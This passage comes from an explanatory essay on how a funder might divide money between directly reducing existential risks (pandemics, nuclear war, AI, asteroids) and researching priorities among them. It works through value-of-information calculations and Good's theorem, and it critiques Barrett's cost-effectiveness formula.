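# Reducing existential risks or studying them first: how to split the effort

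## The choice between reducing existential risks and studying them

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. People who want to lower such risks have limited money and must decide how to split it between reducing the risks directly and studying which ones to work on. A foundation with $100 million, for example, could pay for defences against pandemics, for efforts to make nuclear war less likely, or for work on keeping advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe. It could also spend part of the money on a study of which of the three should get the rest. The study would not reduce any risk directly, and it would leave less money for the work that does. But if the foundation has ranked the three wrongly, a study that corrects the ranking could do more good than anything else it funds.

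### What counts as an existential risk

Most later writers start from the definition of existential risk in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). It covers both the extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Extinction is one of Bostrom's four classes of existential risk. Humanity might instead survive but stagnate forever, for instance after a collapse from which it never recovers. It might reach the highest feasible level of technology, but in a dismal and irreparable form. Or it might reach that level with good prospects and then permanently ruin them.

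Global catastrophic risk is a wider term than existential risk and covers any risk of severe harm to civilisation worldwide, whether or not recovery is possible. *Prioritising existential and catastrophic risk reduction*, Effective Thesis' guide for students looking for a research topic, treats existential risks as a subset of global catastrophic risks and gives the deaths of hundreds of millions of people as an example of global catastrophic harm. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) reports that definitions of both terms vary across the field. In December 2022, the United States Congress added its own definitions to the U.S. Code in an Act that also orders a government assessment of global catastrophic risk. The Act defines existential risk only as the potential for human extinction.

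The definition of existential risk can change how risks rank. Suppose a nuclear war would almost certainly leave survivors but might leave them unable to rebuild. Under the Act's definition, nuclear war is an existential risk only because of the small chance that everyone dies. Under Bostrom's definition, the chance of a permanent collapse also counts, so nuclear war ranks higher even though the facts about it are the same. Anyone comparing risks has to decide early which outcomes to count.

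### Research that lowers a risk and research that compares risks

Mitigation is work that directly lowers the probability of a catastrophe or the harm it would cause. Deflecting an asteroid lowers the probability of an impact, and storing a large amount of food lowers the harm if an impact happens anyway.

Much mitigation is itself research, so people confuse it with priorities research. A virologist who develops a vaccine is doing mitigation, and so is a computer scientist who works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Both apply for research grants and publish papers, but they are trying to produce a countermeasure. Priorities research is meant to show which risks, and which measures against them, deserve the next unit of money or labour. A team that asks whether pandemics or AI should get more of the foundation's $100 million is doing priorities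 research, even if half its members are virologists.

A rough way to tell reducing risks from studying them is to ask whether the research would still help if it succeeded completely but no funder moved money from one risk to another as a result. A vaccine would still protect people, but a comparison of pandemics with AI would have achieved nothing.

Some work both reduces existential risk and studies it. A telescope survey of asteroids gives the warning engineers would need to deflect one, and it also shows how much asteroid risk remains. Alignment research also provides information about the risk it aims to reduce, because years of failure at a technical problem are some evidence that the problem is hard, though the strength of that evidence is disputed. In cases like these the distinction is a matter of degree, and asking what a funder wants from the next grant is more useful than arguing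 about the label.

The overlap also makes it hard to tell how much priorities research exists. Jehn and colleagues found 3,437 documents that mention global catastrophic or existential risk, and put the current output at around 150 a year. But those documents include papers on single hazards, philosophical work on extinction and papers that mention the terms only in passing.

### Where priorities research sits among other kinds

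The nearest established name is "global priorities research". 80,000 Hours' *Global priorities research*, a profile from a careers advice organisation, describes it as working out which causes, interventions, organisations and policies do the most to make the world better. The EA Forum's *Global priorities research* page quotes a similar definition from the Global Priorities Institute, about how to do the most good with limited resources. Both definitions are broader than the foundation needs, because they include whether to work on extinction at all, rather than on poverty or animal welfare. The foundation has already settled that question and wants to know what to do next.

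Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson, writing for the research organisation Convergence, offer a more useful map. They sort research by how directly it bears on action:

- **Values research** asks what is worth wanting, and is roughly the same thing as ethics. One goal it might yield is to minimise existential risk.
- **Strategy research** takes such a goal as given and asks how best to achieve it. Their own example is how to divide resources between existential risks, given how large each risk is and when it is likely to arrive.
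- **Tactics research** takes a piece of the resulting plan and asks how to carry it out. If the plan calls for less competition in the race to human-level AI, a tactical question is how to build trust between the American and Chinese governments.

Informing research provides all of these with facts about the world. A strategist may have an excellent model of how risk levels and timelines (forecasts of when a hazard will arrive) should affect funding, but can't use it until somebody estimates both. Rozendal and colleagues also distinguish "improvement research", which makes the methods of the other kinds better.

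In this classification, priorities research is mostly strategy research, plus the informing research that strategy needs. It shades into tactics when the choice is between particular measures. Rozendal and colleagues say that this boundary is gradual and that one project can belong to several classes. The vaccine laboratory belongs to a later stage, where people carry out the plans. They call this stage implementation and note that it can consist of more research, which again blurs the line between studying risks and reducing them.

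The foundation's study would probably cover questions like those in Convergence Analysis' *Crucial questions for longtermists* (longtermists are people who give great weight to the long-run future). Under nuclear weapons, the paper lists the likelihood of different kinds of nuclear war, the number of weapons each side would use, and the severity of the nuclear winter that might follow, when soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail. Under pandemics, it separates natural outbreaks from engineered ones, and accidental releases from deliberate ones. For AI, the questions include how hard the safety problem is and whether other people would deal with it adequately without longtermists' help. This last question is easy to overlook, but spending on a large risk that others are about to fix may be a poor use of the foundation's money.

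Some questions arise only when somebody looks at several risks together. Effective Thesis relays one about correlated risks. If the conditions that would bring a nuclear war would also bring an engineered pandemic, the pandemic may destroy the world even if the war is prevented, so preventing the war is worth less than it seemed. Specialists in nuclear policy or pandemics have little reason to work on this question.

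Writers disagree on whether to call such comparisons ranking "between causes" or "within a cause". Rozendal and colleagues count existential risk reduction as one cause, so they treat the comparison of AI with pandemics as a question within it. In the discussion of *Doing prioritization better*, a 2025 analysis from the research group Rethink Priorities, one reader pointed out that the label depends on how narrowly causes are defined, and the writers agreed that with narrow enough definitions the distinction disappears in practice. The foundation can ignore the label because it has the same three options either way.

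### Expected value and diminishing returns

None of the foundation's options has a certain result, so it needs a way to compare gambles. The usual way is to compare their expected values. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. As an invented example, suppose a $10 million vaccine programme has a one in ten chance of lowering this century's existential risk by 0.1 percentage points, and otherwise does nothing. Its expected reduction is 0.01 points. A diplomatic effort at the same price that is certain to lower the risk by 0.005 points is more dependable, but its expected reduction is half as large.

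Bostrom argues that existential risk matters enormously because of the number of future lives at stake. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, at least 10<sup>16</sup> human lives of normal length could still be lived on it. Lowering existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point is then worth at least 100 million lives in expectation. Even if this is a good reason to work on existential risk, it doesn't help in choosing between pandemics and AI, because the same number multiplies the value of both. That choice depends on cost-effectiveness, the reduction in the probability of catastrophe per unit of money or labour spent.

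The probability estimates are also poor. Bostrom reports that people who have examined the matter typically put total existential risk this century at 10 to 20 per cent, and says these estimates rely heavily on subjective judgement. Dividing that total among particular hazards and estimating how much $10 million would change each share requires even more judgement.

Cost-effectiveness also tends to fall as a field receives more money, which economists call diminishing returns. The first $10 million in a neglected field can hire the best people and fund the obvious projects, leaving less promising options for the tenth $10 million. A funder therefore needs to know where the next million would achieve most, rather than which risk is largest. The foundation might rightly begin with pandemics and find, $40 million later, that more money would achieve more if spent on nuclear risk. Studies probably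 have diminishing returns too. A first careful comparison of three risks could reverse their order, but a fifth would more likely make only small changes to the estimates.

### When a study is worth its price

A study is valuable to a funder only if it helps someone act better. Suppose a foundation plans to spend all its money on pandemic defences. If every plausible result would still rank pandemic defences first, the study won't change what the foundation does and so is worth nothing to it, however interesting the findings are. But if there is a fair chance that the study will show AI safety work to be three times as effective, its value is that chance multiplied by the gain from redirecting all the money still unspent.

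The same study is worth more to a funder who is unsure, has a lot left to spend, and has options that may differ widely in how much they achieve. A funder who has already promised the whole budget should not pay for it unless other people will use the answer. Rozendal and colleagues, who want more strategy research, grant that there may already be enough strategic knowledge to act on and too few people willing and able to act on it, in which case the money would do more good in lobbying. Research also takes time, and a hazard can arrive before it is finished.

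### The question in print, and four answers

Anthony Barrett of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute explicitly addresses the split in *Value of GCR Information* (2017), where GCR stands for global catastrophic risk. Many earlier writers had argued that preventing a global catastrophe deserves very high priority, and published estimates of its value ranged from $10 billion to infinity. Barrett replied that knowing the priority is high is not enough to decide what to fund. He wrote that one basic question is how much to allocate to measures that reduce risk directly and how much to research that informs those measures. In his model, a decision maker first chooses whether to pay for research and then, with or without its results, whether to pay for risk reduction.

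Barrett defines research as any study that narrows the uncertainty about the size of a risk or the effect of a measure, and he wants it to cover all the major risks together. He agrees that research is generally worth most when it has a real chance of informing a choice, although under his formula it can have some value even when the best measure stays the same. He provides a method of calculation and a deliberately simple example, but does not recommend a share of the budget for research.

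Rozendal and colleagues would study existential risks first, because they think people do not yet know well enough which actions help, which make no difference and which do harm. The case for acting on present estimates is that even poor estimates may favour some measures clearly enough to act on, and that a catastrophe may come before a long study pays off. Dividing the effort makes sense if both study and action have diminishing returns and if funders can learn some of what they need to know only by trying things. It is also possible to doubt that study can rank the risks at all. A commenter on Rozendal and colleagues' article comes close to this view. He believes that many ideas capable of overturning present plans are still undiscovered, and he doubts that this kind of research can find them.

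## How to calculate what knowledge about risks is worth

A funder can calculate the most it should pay for a study before it is done. The funder compares what it expects to achieve by deciding now with what it expects to achieve by deciding after seeing the results. The difference is the value of information. An invented example with only two risks, A and B, shows each step.

### Choosing without a study

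The foundation with $100 million doesn't know which risk, A or B, responds better to money. It thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that A does, in which case each unit of money reduces the probability of catastrophe by 10 if spent on A and by 2 if spent on B. It thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that B does, in which case the reductions are 1 for A and 8 for B. The reductions are measured in an arbitrary small unit of probability.

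| | Facts favour A (probability 0.6) | Facts favour B (probability 0.4) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund A | 10 | 1 | 6.4 |
| Fund B | 2 | 8 | 4.4 |

The expected result of funding A is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4, and the expected result of funding B is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4. Without a study the foundation should fund A, even though there is a 40 per cent chance that B would do better. Splitting the money wouldn't raise the expected result, because the example assumes that returns don't diminish.

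### Perfect information

Now suppose a study would reveal for certain which risk the facts favour. There is a 60 per cent chance that they favour A, in which case the foundation will fund A and achieve 10. There is a 40 per cent chance that they favour B, in which case it will fund B and achieve 8. Before it sees the result, the foundation therefore expects to achieve 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2.

That is 2.8 more than the 6.4 it expects without a study, and this gain is the expected value of perfect information. All of it comes from the 40 per cent chance that the study leads the foundation to switch from A to B and get 8 instead of 1 (0.4 × 7 = 2.8). If the facts favour A, the foundation keeps its existing plan and gains nothing from the study.

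The study also costs money. If it takes a share *s* of the budget, the foundation has 1 − *s* left to spend on the better risk. The study breaks even when (1 − *s*) × 9.2 = 6.4, so *s* is about 0.30. This is the break-even share, the share of the budget at which paying for the study does as well as acting without it. For a $100 million budget, that is about $30 million, so a $20 million study would be worth funding, but if the study cost $40 million, the foundation would do better to fund A straight away.

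A foundation with $1 million has the same break-even share of 30 per cent, but that is only $300,000, which may not pay for a good study.

### A study that is right 80 per cent of the time

No real study of pandemics or nuclear war will give a certain answer. Suppose the study gives the right answer with probability 0.8, whichever answer is right. The first step is to calculate the probability of each combination of the true answer and the study's finding.

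| | Study finds for A | Study finds for B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts favour A | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Facts favour B | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.56 | 0.44 | 1.00 |

The next step is to revise the original probabilities in light of the finding, which is called a Bayesian update. If the study finds for A, the probability that the facts favour A rises from 0.60 to 0.48 ÷ 0.56, or about 0.857. Funding A then has an expected result of 0.857 × 10 + 0.143 × 1 = 8.71, against 2.86 for B, so the foundation funds A.

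If the study's result favours B, the probability that the facts favour A falls to 0.12 ÷ 0.44, or about 0.273. The expected result is now 3.45 from funding A and 6.36 from funding B. The foundation switches to B, although there is still more than a one in four chance that A is the better choice.

The last step is to weight the two results by how likely each finding is: 0.56 × 8.71 + 0.44 × 6.36 = 7.68. The study is worth 7.68 − 6.4 = 1.28. The break-even share is 1 − 6.4 ÷ 7.68, or about 17 per cent.

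The study has a 0.32 probability of rightly moving the foundation from A to B, which gains 7, and a 0.12 probability of wrongly doing so, which loses 8. The expected net gain is therefore (0.32 × 7) − (0.12 × 8) = 2.24 − 0.96 = 1.28.

Lowering the study's accuracy from 100 to 80 per cent removes more than half of its value, and a somewhat worse study has no value at all:

| Accuracy of the study | Expected result | Break-even share |
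|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.20 | 30% |
| 90% | 8.44 | 24% |
| 80% | 7.68 | 17% |
| 70% | 6.92 | 7.5% |
| 60% | 6.40 | 0% |

At 60 per cent accuracy, a finding for B leaves the foundation thinking that the facts are equally likely to favour either risk. Funding A then has an expected result of 5.5 and funding B has one of 5, so the foundation funds A whatever the study finds and can't use what it has learned. If it followed the study's finding anyway, its overall expected result would be 6.16, which is lower than with no study.

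### The general formula, and when it gives zero

In general, let *p*(*s*) be the probability that the state of the world is *s*, and let *u*(*a*, *s*) be what action *a* achieves in that state. Then:

Expected value of perfect information = Σ<sub>s</sub> *p*(*s*) max<sub>a</sub> *u*(*a*, *s*) − max<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>s</sub> *p*(*s*) *u*(*a*, *s*)

The symbol Σ means adding up over all states, and "max" means taking the best action. The first term is the average value if the funder can pick the best action for each state (9.2 in the example), and the second is the average value of the best single action for all states (6.4). *Using social values in the prioritization of research*, which applies the formula to ecology, credits it to the decision theorists Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer. For an imperfect study, the first term uses the possible findings instead of the states, and the funder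 picks the best action after each finding, using the updated probabilities.

Learning the true state is worth nothing when the same action is best in every possible state. If B achieved only 0.5 instead of 8, A would be the better choice in both states, so the study would be worth nothing even though the foundation's money might achieve either 10 or 1. An imperfect study can be worth nothing even when the best action differs between states, because the same action may still come out best after every possible finding.

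Health researchers use the same calculation to decide what to study first. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the value of learning everything from the value of learning one uncertain quantity, called partial perfect information. To see why this matters, suppose that A achieves 10 or 1 and B achieves 2 or 8, with the same probabilities as before, but that the two are now independent. Learning only about A raises the expected result from 6.4 to 7.76, and learning only about B raises it to 7.04. Learning about both also gives 7.76, because the foundation can choose correctly once it knows how good A is, since 10 is better than either possible result for B and 1 is worse than either. Comparing risks may therefore require much less than a full account of each one.

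### Good's theorem

As the study in the example gets worse, its value falls to zero but never below. The statistician I. J. Good proved the general result in 1967: free information never lowers the expected utility of someone who uses it rationally. Expected utility is expected value with outcomes measured by how much the decision maker wants them.

Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces several earlier versions of the argument. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in a note that was not published in his lifetime, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931.

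The proof relies on the fact that a decision maker who has seen the evidence can still do what they would have done without it. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, explain this with taxes. Suppose a government can either impose one tax regime on the whole United States or choose the best regime from the same list for each State. Choosing for each State does at least as well in every State, so it does at least as well in total. The possible findings of a study are like the States, and choosing an action after the study is like choosing a regime for each State. Choosing before the study is equally good only if one action is best after every finding, which is the zero-value condition again.

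The theorem concerns expectations, so a study can still mislead, as the example's does with probability 0.12 when it moves the foundation away from A by mistake. It also depends on several assumptions:

- **The information is free.** Ahmed and Salow stress that this rules out costs in time and lost opportunities as well as money. The theorem therefore can't show that a funder should wait for a study while a hazard gets closer.
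- **The decision maker will use the information properly.** Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, points out that Good needs people to be certain that they will update their probabilities correctly.
- **The person who learns is the person who decides.** According to Neth, Good himself noted in 1974 that the argument fails when one person decides whether somebody else should learn more before acting.
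- **Learning doesn't change what the actions achieve.** *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives the case of a reader who would enjoy a crime novel less after finding out who the villain is.

Neth's objection has some force even for a careful foundation. Suppose the board in the example might misread the 80 per cent study and do the opposite of what it supports, which has an expected result of only 3.12. If the chance of this is above 28 per cent, the foundation should turn the study down even if it is free. A complete reversal is an extreme error, but a board that tends to find its own favourite risk in any report makes a milder version of it.

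The assumption about who decides is harder to satisfy. A funder who pays for priorities research in the hope that governments or other foundations will act on it is relying on them to have similar goals and to interpret the results well. Good's proof doesn't cover that case. The research may still be a good idea, but the funder has to justify it by what those governments and foundations are likely to do with the results.

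Studying a risk can also change it. A detailed public account of how to engineer a pandemic could make such a pandemic more likely, so its expected value could be negative even if it cost nothing to produce.

Ahmed and Salow's own counterexample is stranger. It involves an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions. A glance shows where the hand points only to within one place on either side. Whether or not they glance first, a person can buy a bet that the position is odd or a bet that it is even, each costing 60 cents and paying $1. With no information, both are bad bets, so the person buys neither. But if the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of those are even, so the person buys the "even" bet and loses. A glance leads to the losing bet at every position, so it is better not to look. The case depends on the disputed idea that people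 can have evidence without knowing exactly what their evidence is. I doubt it matters much for a written study, whose findings the reader can look up again.

The theorem also assumes precise probabilities. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that it doesn't hold for people whose probabilities are imprecise.

### Barrett's way of avoiding a price on lives

The two-risk example measures everything in reductions of risk and assumes a fixed budget, but a government usually has to decide how much to spend as well as what to spend it on. The standard method in health economics is to convert health into money. Jackson and colleagues explain that the planner sets a price for each unit of health, multiplies it by the units gained and subtracts the cost to get the net benefit. NICE, which judges whether new drugs are good value for Britain's health service, uses a price of about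 £20,000 to £30,000 for a year of life in full health. With such a price, the planner can calculate the value of information in pounds.

Barrett thinks this is a poor fit for global catastrophes. Published estimates of the value of preventing one vary too widely to set a price, and he doubts that the usual prices for saving a life make sense when all of civilisation is at stake. So he compares measures only by how much they lower the annual probability of a global catastrophe per dollar. He treats every event above a certain threshold as equally bad, so the comparison doesn't depend on the size of the loss.

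His rule is to choose whatever gives the largest reduction per dollar. A study is worth buying as long as the reduction per dollar, with the study's price added to the bill, is at least as high as it would have been without the study. If *w* is the most the study could be worth, then at the limit:

reduction before ÷ cost before = reduction after ÷ (cost after + *w*)

"Before" refers to the measure the decision maker would choose without the study, and "after" to the one they would choose with it. Rearranging gives:

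*w* = cost before × (reduction after ÷ reduction before) − cost after

Suppose the best known measure costs $10 billion and lowers the risk by 2 units, or $5 billion per unit. Researchers then do a study and find another $10 billion measure that lowers the risk by 3 units. At the old rate, 3 units would have cost $15 billion, so the study was worth $5 billion.

### Asteroids, dark comets and nuclear war

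Barrett tries the formula on a model with three hazards:

| Hazard | Assumed annual probability of global catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Visible asteroids and comets | About 1 in 2 million, uncertain by a factor of two |
| Dark comets | Between zero and about 1 in 75,000, with a further factor of two |
| Nuclear war | Between zero and 1 in 1,000, most likely 1 in 10,000 |

Barrett's estimate for visible objects starts from the rate at which objects at least a kilometre wide hit the Earth, about once in 300,000 years. Astronomers have found most of these objects and ruled out a serious threat from them in the next century, so he counts only the 15 per cent that he assumes are still undiscovered. Dark comets reflect so little light that telescopes may not detect them until they are heading for the Earth. Nobody knows how many there are, so he gives them a much wider range. By his estimates, nuclear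 war is far more likely than either kind of impact, and its probability is also more uncertain.

There are two measures to choose from. Tracking and redirecting asteroids costs $250 million a year for 30 years, or $7.5 billion in total, and removes between 10 and 90 per cent of the risk from visible objects. It does nothing about dark comets or nuclear war. Stockpiling a year's food for 7 billion people costs $1.8 trillion, at about 70 cents per person per day. Barrett assumes that the food removes between 10 and 90 per cent of the risk from each of the three hazards, because it could keep people alive when dust or smoke in the atmosphere ruins harvests.

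The $1.8 trillion may overstate the real cost. Barrett notes that people could eat the food before it spoils and replace it, so most of the money wouldn't be lost. He also warns that his figures don't include newer sky surveys, which have often lowered estimates of impact risk.

On average, the measures lower the annual probability of catastrophe by these amounts per dollar:

| | Asteroid redirection | Food stockpiles |
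|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war included | 4 × 10<sup>−17</sup> | 1 × 10<sup>−16</sup> |
| Nuclear war left out | 4 × 10<sup>−17</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>−18</sup> |

These figures are easy to check. With all three hazards, the average annual probability is about 0.0375 per cent. The stockpile removes half of that on average, and dividing by $1.8 trillion gives a reduction of 1 × 10<sup>−16</sup> per dollar. Without nuclear war, the stockpile appears about fifty times less cost-effective, and redirection becomes the better investment. I find this the most convincing part of the paper. An asteroid specialist who compared the two measures only as protection against impacts would correctly prefer redirection for that purpose, but would miss that the stockpile reduces total risk more per dollar.

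Barrett then ran 10,000 random draws. In each draw, the software picked a value for every uncertain input from its assumed range and calculated which measure was more cost-effective. With nuclear war included, food was more cost-effective with probability 0.8. Without nuclear war, redirection was more cost-effective with probability 0.999. He reports that perfect information is worth $2 billion with nuclear war included and $400 million without it.

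### The average of a ratio

The formula works for a single set of numbers, but there is a problem when reductions and costs are uncertain and Barrett has to average them. He starts with the average of a ratio (reduction divided by cost) and replaces it with a ratio of averages (average reduction divided by average cost). He justifies this by saying that the operations are linear and that reductions and costs are uncorrelated.

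But dividing by an uncertain quantity isn't linear. Suppose a measure always lowers risk by 30 units and is equally likely to cost $5 billion or $15 billion. It achieves either 6 or 2 units per billion dollars, so the average of the ratio is 4. The average cost is $10 billion, so the ratio of the averages is 3. The two results differ even though the reduction is constant and therefore uncorrelated with the cost.

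The replacement is valid in some cases. *When Moments of Ratios are Ratios of Moments* (2001) gives the condition that the ratio must be independent of its denominator. For Barrett, that would mean the planner could learn nothing about a measure's cost from its cost-effectiveness.

His example also has this problem, even though both measures have fixed prices, because the decision maker may choose either measure after the study. The cost is then $7.5 billion in some draws and $1.8 trillion in others, and the more expensive measure usually brings a much larger reduction.

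The results depend heavily on whether the averaging is done before or after *w* is calculated. Barrett writes that the software used the sampled values directly in each draw, which suggests that it calculated *w* for each draw and then averaged the results. A rough calculation done this way with his inputs gives figures close to his $2 billion and $400 million. The derivation, however, puts the averages into the formula first, which gives quite different figures.

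In the case without nuclear war, the decision maker switches to food with probability 0.001, so the average cost after the study is 0.999 × $7.5 billion + 0.001 × $1.8 trillion, or about $9.3 billion. Even with the most favourable inputs for food, the average reduction rises by less than 9 per cent. The formula then gives at most $7.5 billion × 1.09 − $9.3 billion, a loss of more than $1 billion. With nuclear war included, the same method gives a gain of probably well over $100 billion, because one time in five the decision maker spends $7.5 billion instead of $1.8 trillion.

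A negative value for perfect information doesn't violate Good's theorem, because the theorem applies to people who maximise expected utility. Barrett's decision maker instead chooses the option with the highest ratio, whatever its total cost. In the rare draws where food has the highest ratio by a small margin, this person spends $1.8 trillion at a worse rate than they had expected to get from redirection.

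Health economists have had related problems. *A Tutorial on Net Benefit Regression for Real-World Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* says that cost-effectiveness ratios raise statistical difficulties that net benefit avoids. But calculating net benefit requires a price for each unit of health, and Barrett was trying to avoid using such a price.

### Where the $400 million comes from

The $400 million is also odd because, on the standard account, the study should be worth almost nothing. Without nuclear war, redirection is the best measure with probability 0.999, so the study almost never changes the choice.

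Barrett says that his formula can give a study positive value even if the best measure stays the same, provided the study is cheap and reduces uncertainty enough. I don't think this is right. If the draws before and after the study are the same, the reduction and the cost both cancel out, and *w* is zero. If he uses averages, *w* is also zero, because a planner can't expect a study to move the average in a known direction.

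The formula gives a positive value only if it treats the reductions before and after as separate random draws. Suppose a measure lowers risk by either 1 or 3 units with equal chance. Dividing one independent draw by another gives 1, 3, ⅓ or 1, which average 1⅓. The information's value would then come out as a third of the measure's cost, even though neither the choice nor the expected reduction had changed.

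So if the software worked draw by draw, the whole $400 million must come from the draws where food wins. That happens in only one draw in a thousand, or about ten of the 10,000, so each of those draws must contribute around $400 billion on average.

The amounts are so large because, for a switch from asteroid redirection to food, the formula values the reduction in risk at what it would have cost through redirection. Food costs 240 times as much as redirection, so it is the better choice only when it lowers the risk more than 240 times as much. The formula therefore values that reduction at more than $1.8 trillion of redirection, which nobody could buy. The whole redirection programme costs $7.5 billion, and spending more on it could not remove more than the small risk from visible objects.

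The figure is more believable if we assume that the funder has a fixed budget of $7.5 billion and can buy part of either measure at the same cost-effectiveness as the whole. Without nuclear war, food's cost-effectiveness is only about a third of redirection's average, even with the inputs most favourable to food that Barrett allows. Switching to food one time in a thousand therefore raises the funder's expected result by less than 0.04 per cent. This makes perfect information worth less than $3 million, under a hundredth of Barrett's figure.

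The $2 billion has a better basis, because the study would change the choice one time in five, but it is still a strange quantity. If the software worked draw by draw, redirection saves an average of about $10 billion in the draws where it wins, which comes to $2 billion averaged over all draws. That saving is the extra amount the decision maker would have paid to get redirection's small reduction in risk by buying part of a food stockpile instead. A planner who wanted the much larger reduction from a full stockpile would need another calculation.

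Barrett wants to avoid putting a price on lives, but that doesn't require his formula. The two-risk example also avoids it, by fixing the budget and calculating what share could go to a study. This works well for a foundation, which usually knows roughly what it has to spend. It works less well for a government that could find another trillion dollars if the case were strong enough, because such a government probably has to ask how much a reduction in risk is worth.

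### Budgets, timing and imperfect studies

Barrett acknowledges most of what his model leaves out, including a budget limit. His decision maker can spend $1.8 trillion as easily as $7.5 billion, but the foundation with $100 million could afford neither. It could at most add to somebody else's programme, and Barrett's averages for whole programmes don't show what such an addition would achieve. He suggests that a real planner could fund measures in order of cost-effectiveness until the money runs out.

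The model also leaves out time. Its probabilities stay constant from year to year, and it doesn't include the length of the study or the risk of a catastrophe while people wait for the results. He thinks planners could add these, but says that deciding exactly when to research and when to act could make the calculation much more complicated.

Both of Barrett's figures are for perfect information, so even if the formula were right they would only be upper limits. He leaves out the study's actual cost and doesn't estimate how accurate a real study would be. In the two-risk example, the value fell from 2.8 with perfect information to 1.28 with a study that is right 80 per cent of the time. Nobody has measured how often studies of existential risk are right, and most of these catastrophes have never happened, so a funder has to guess the accuracy too.

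The threshold for a catastrophe is also a problem for anyone who cares mainly about existential risk, because Barrett counts every war above it as the same loss, whether or not civilisation recovers. Food stockpiles might do much more to prevent one of these outcomes than the other. He recommends repeating the calculation with different thresholds to see whether the best measure changes.

He also proposes a way to start without good estimates of everything. Planners would first build a shallow model of all the major risks and measures, with a rough range for each number. They would then use the value of information to decide which part to study in more detail, and repeat this as the estimates improved. Judging by the two-risk example, this could save a lot of work, since some of the uncertain numbers may not affect the choice.

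## The case for studying the risks first

A study can be very valuable to a funder who might otherwise do harm. Bostrom makes this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on the dangers of advanced AI. For many key quantities, he writes, "we are radically uncertain even about their sign". Someone this uncertain doesn't know whether a well-meant action will lower the risk or raise it, so he expects analysis to have an unusually high value.

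Some invented numbers show why. Suppose the foundation could pay for a campaign to make governments take a dangerous new technology seriously. If governments respond with safety rules, the campaign lowers the probability of catastrophe by 5 units. If they respond with a military programme, it raises the probability by 4 units. The foundation thinks the two responses are equally likely, so it expects the campaign to lower the probability by 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 4 = 0.5 units on average.

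If the foundation could learn the response in advance, it would run the campaign only when it helps, and the expected result would be 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. Perfect information is therefore worth 2, four times the campaign's expected result without it. All of that value comes from the chance that the campaign would do harm. The break-even share is 80 per cent, compared with 30 per cent in the two-risk example.

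Rozendal and colleagues extend Bostrom's argument about AI to existential risks in general. They give the example of people who approach the wrong policymakers, or approach the right ones badly, and so make governments less likely to take existential risk seriously. Mistakes like this can be hard to undo. Rozendal and colleagues add that people who skip strategy research still act on some theory of what works, usually one that nobody has examined.

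They also think strategy research is less likely than direct action to cause harm, because its recommendations are general and people have time to correct them before anyone acts. This argument is only partly convincing, because a wrong ranking of AI and pandemics could misdirect the foundation's whole budget, while a tactical mistake may spoil one campaign.

### The S-curve

In Rozendal and colleagues' model, the value of more research at each level (values, strategy or tactics) depends on how mature that level is, so they don't claim that study should always come before action. They expect the total value of research at one level to follow an S-curve as knowledge grows, almost flat at first, then steep, then flat again. The slope at any point shows how much a little more research would add.

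Early research on strategy is slow for two reasons. First, researchers may not have settled which goal to pursue. Someone who is unsure whether to prevent extinction or reduce the suffering of farm animals could spend years on a strategy for the wrong goal. Second, researchers haven't yet agreed on the central questions or what the terms mean, and they have to separate the questions from each other before they can answer any of them. More work on values won't help with this second problem, so somebody has to put up with slow progress for a while.

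The curve is steepest in the middle phase. Answers from the level above now rule out irrelevant questions, so more projects produce something useful. Each success also raises several new questions, and Rozendal and colleagues expect exponential growth for a time.

In the late phase, researchers have either answered the big questions or found that they can't. Some of the remaining questions are conceptually hard, some need information that nobody has yet, and some belong to the level below, which has meanwhile been through its own early phase. At this point, another researcher would achieve more by working on tactics than on strategy.

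Rozendal and colleagues turn this into a rule of thumb that people should work at the highest level that is most sensitive to new information. They think people who want to reduce existential risk are settled enough on that goal but have only a basic understanding of how to achieve it, so strategy is the right level. They list several open questions whose answers could change priorities substantially, including how existential risk is spread over its possible causes and how likely civilisation is to recover from a collapse. If recovery is almost certain, for example, the foundation has less reason to spend money on preventing nuclear war.

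Rozendal and colleagues propose the S-curve but give no measurements to support it. It also fits their conclusion less well than they suggest. They argue that strategy research is highly valuable because the field is immature, but in their model the least mature field is on the flat part of the curve, where more research adds little. Their argument holds only if the field is already close to the steep part, or if funders will pay for years of slow progress to get there.

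### A small study and a large budget

Research usually costs little compared with the money it can redirect. Suppose the foundation spends $2 million of its $100 million on a study. If the study changes nothing, the foundation loses 2 per cent of what it could have achieved. If the study leads it to move the remaining $98 million to work that is three times as cost-effective, it achieves almost three times as much. The study is worth funding if the chance of such a move is more than about 1 per cent. If the better work is only 10 per cent more cost-effective, the chance has to be more than about 20 per cent. These figures assume that the study never leads the foundation to choose less cost-effective work and that the better work can absorb all $98 million without diminishing returns.

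Researchers can also try to redirect somebody else's money. Rethink Priorities has a model for estimating the value of such work, which it built for research on global health and animal welfare. The calculation has five steps:

1. Estimate the chance that a report changes a funder's grants. This is the chance of finding a suitable funder, times the chance that the report recommends a change, times the chance that the funder follows the recommendation.
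2. Multiply by the amount the funder could redirect each year.
3. Compare how much good that money does now with how much it would do under the recommendation.
4. Multiply by the number of years before the funder would have made the change anyway.
5. Compare the result with the cost of the research, including the time spent finding the funder.

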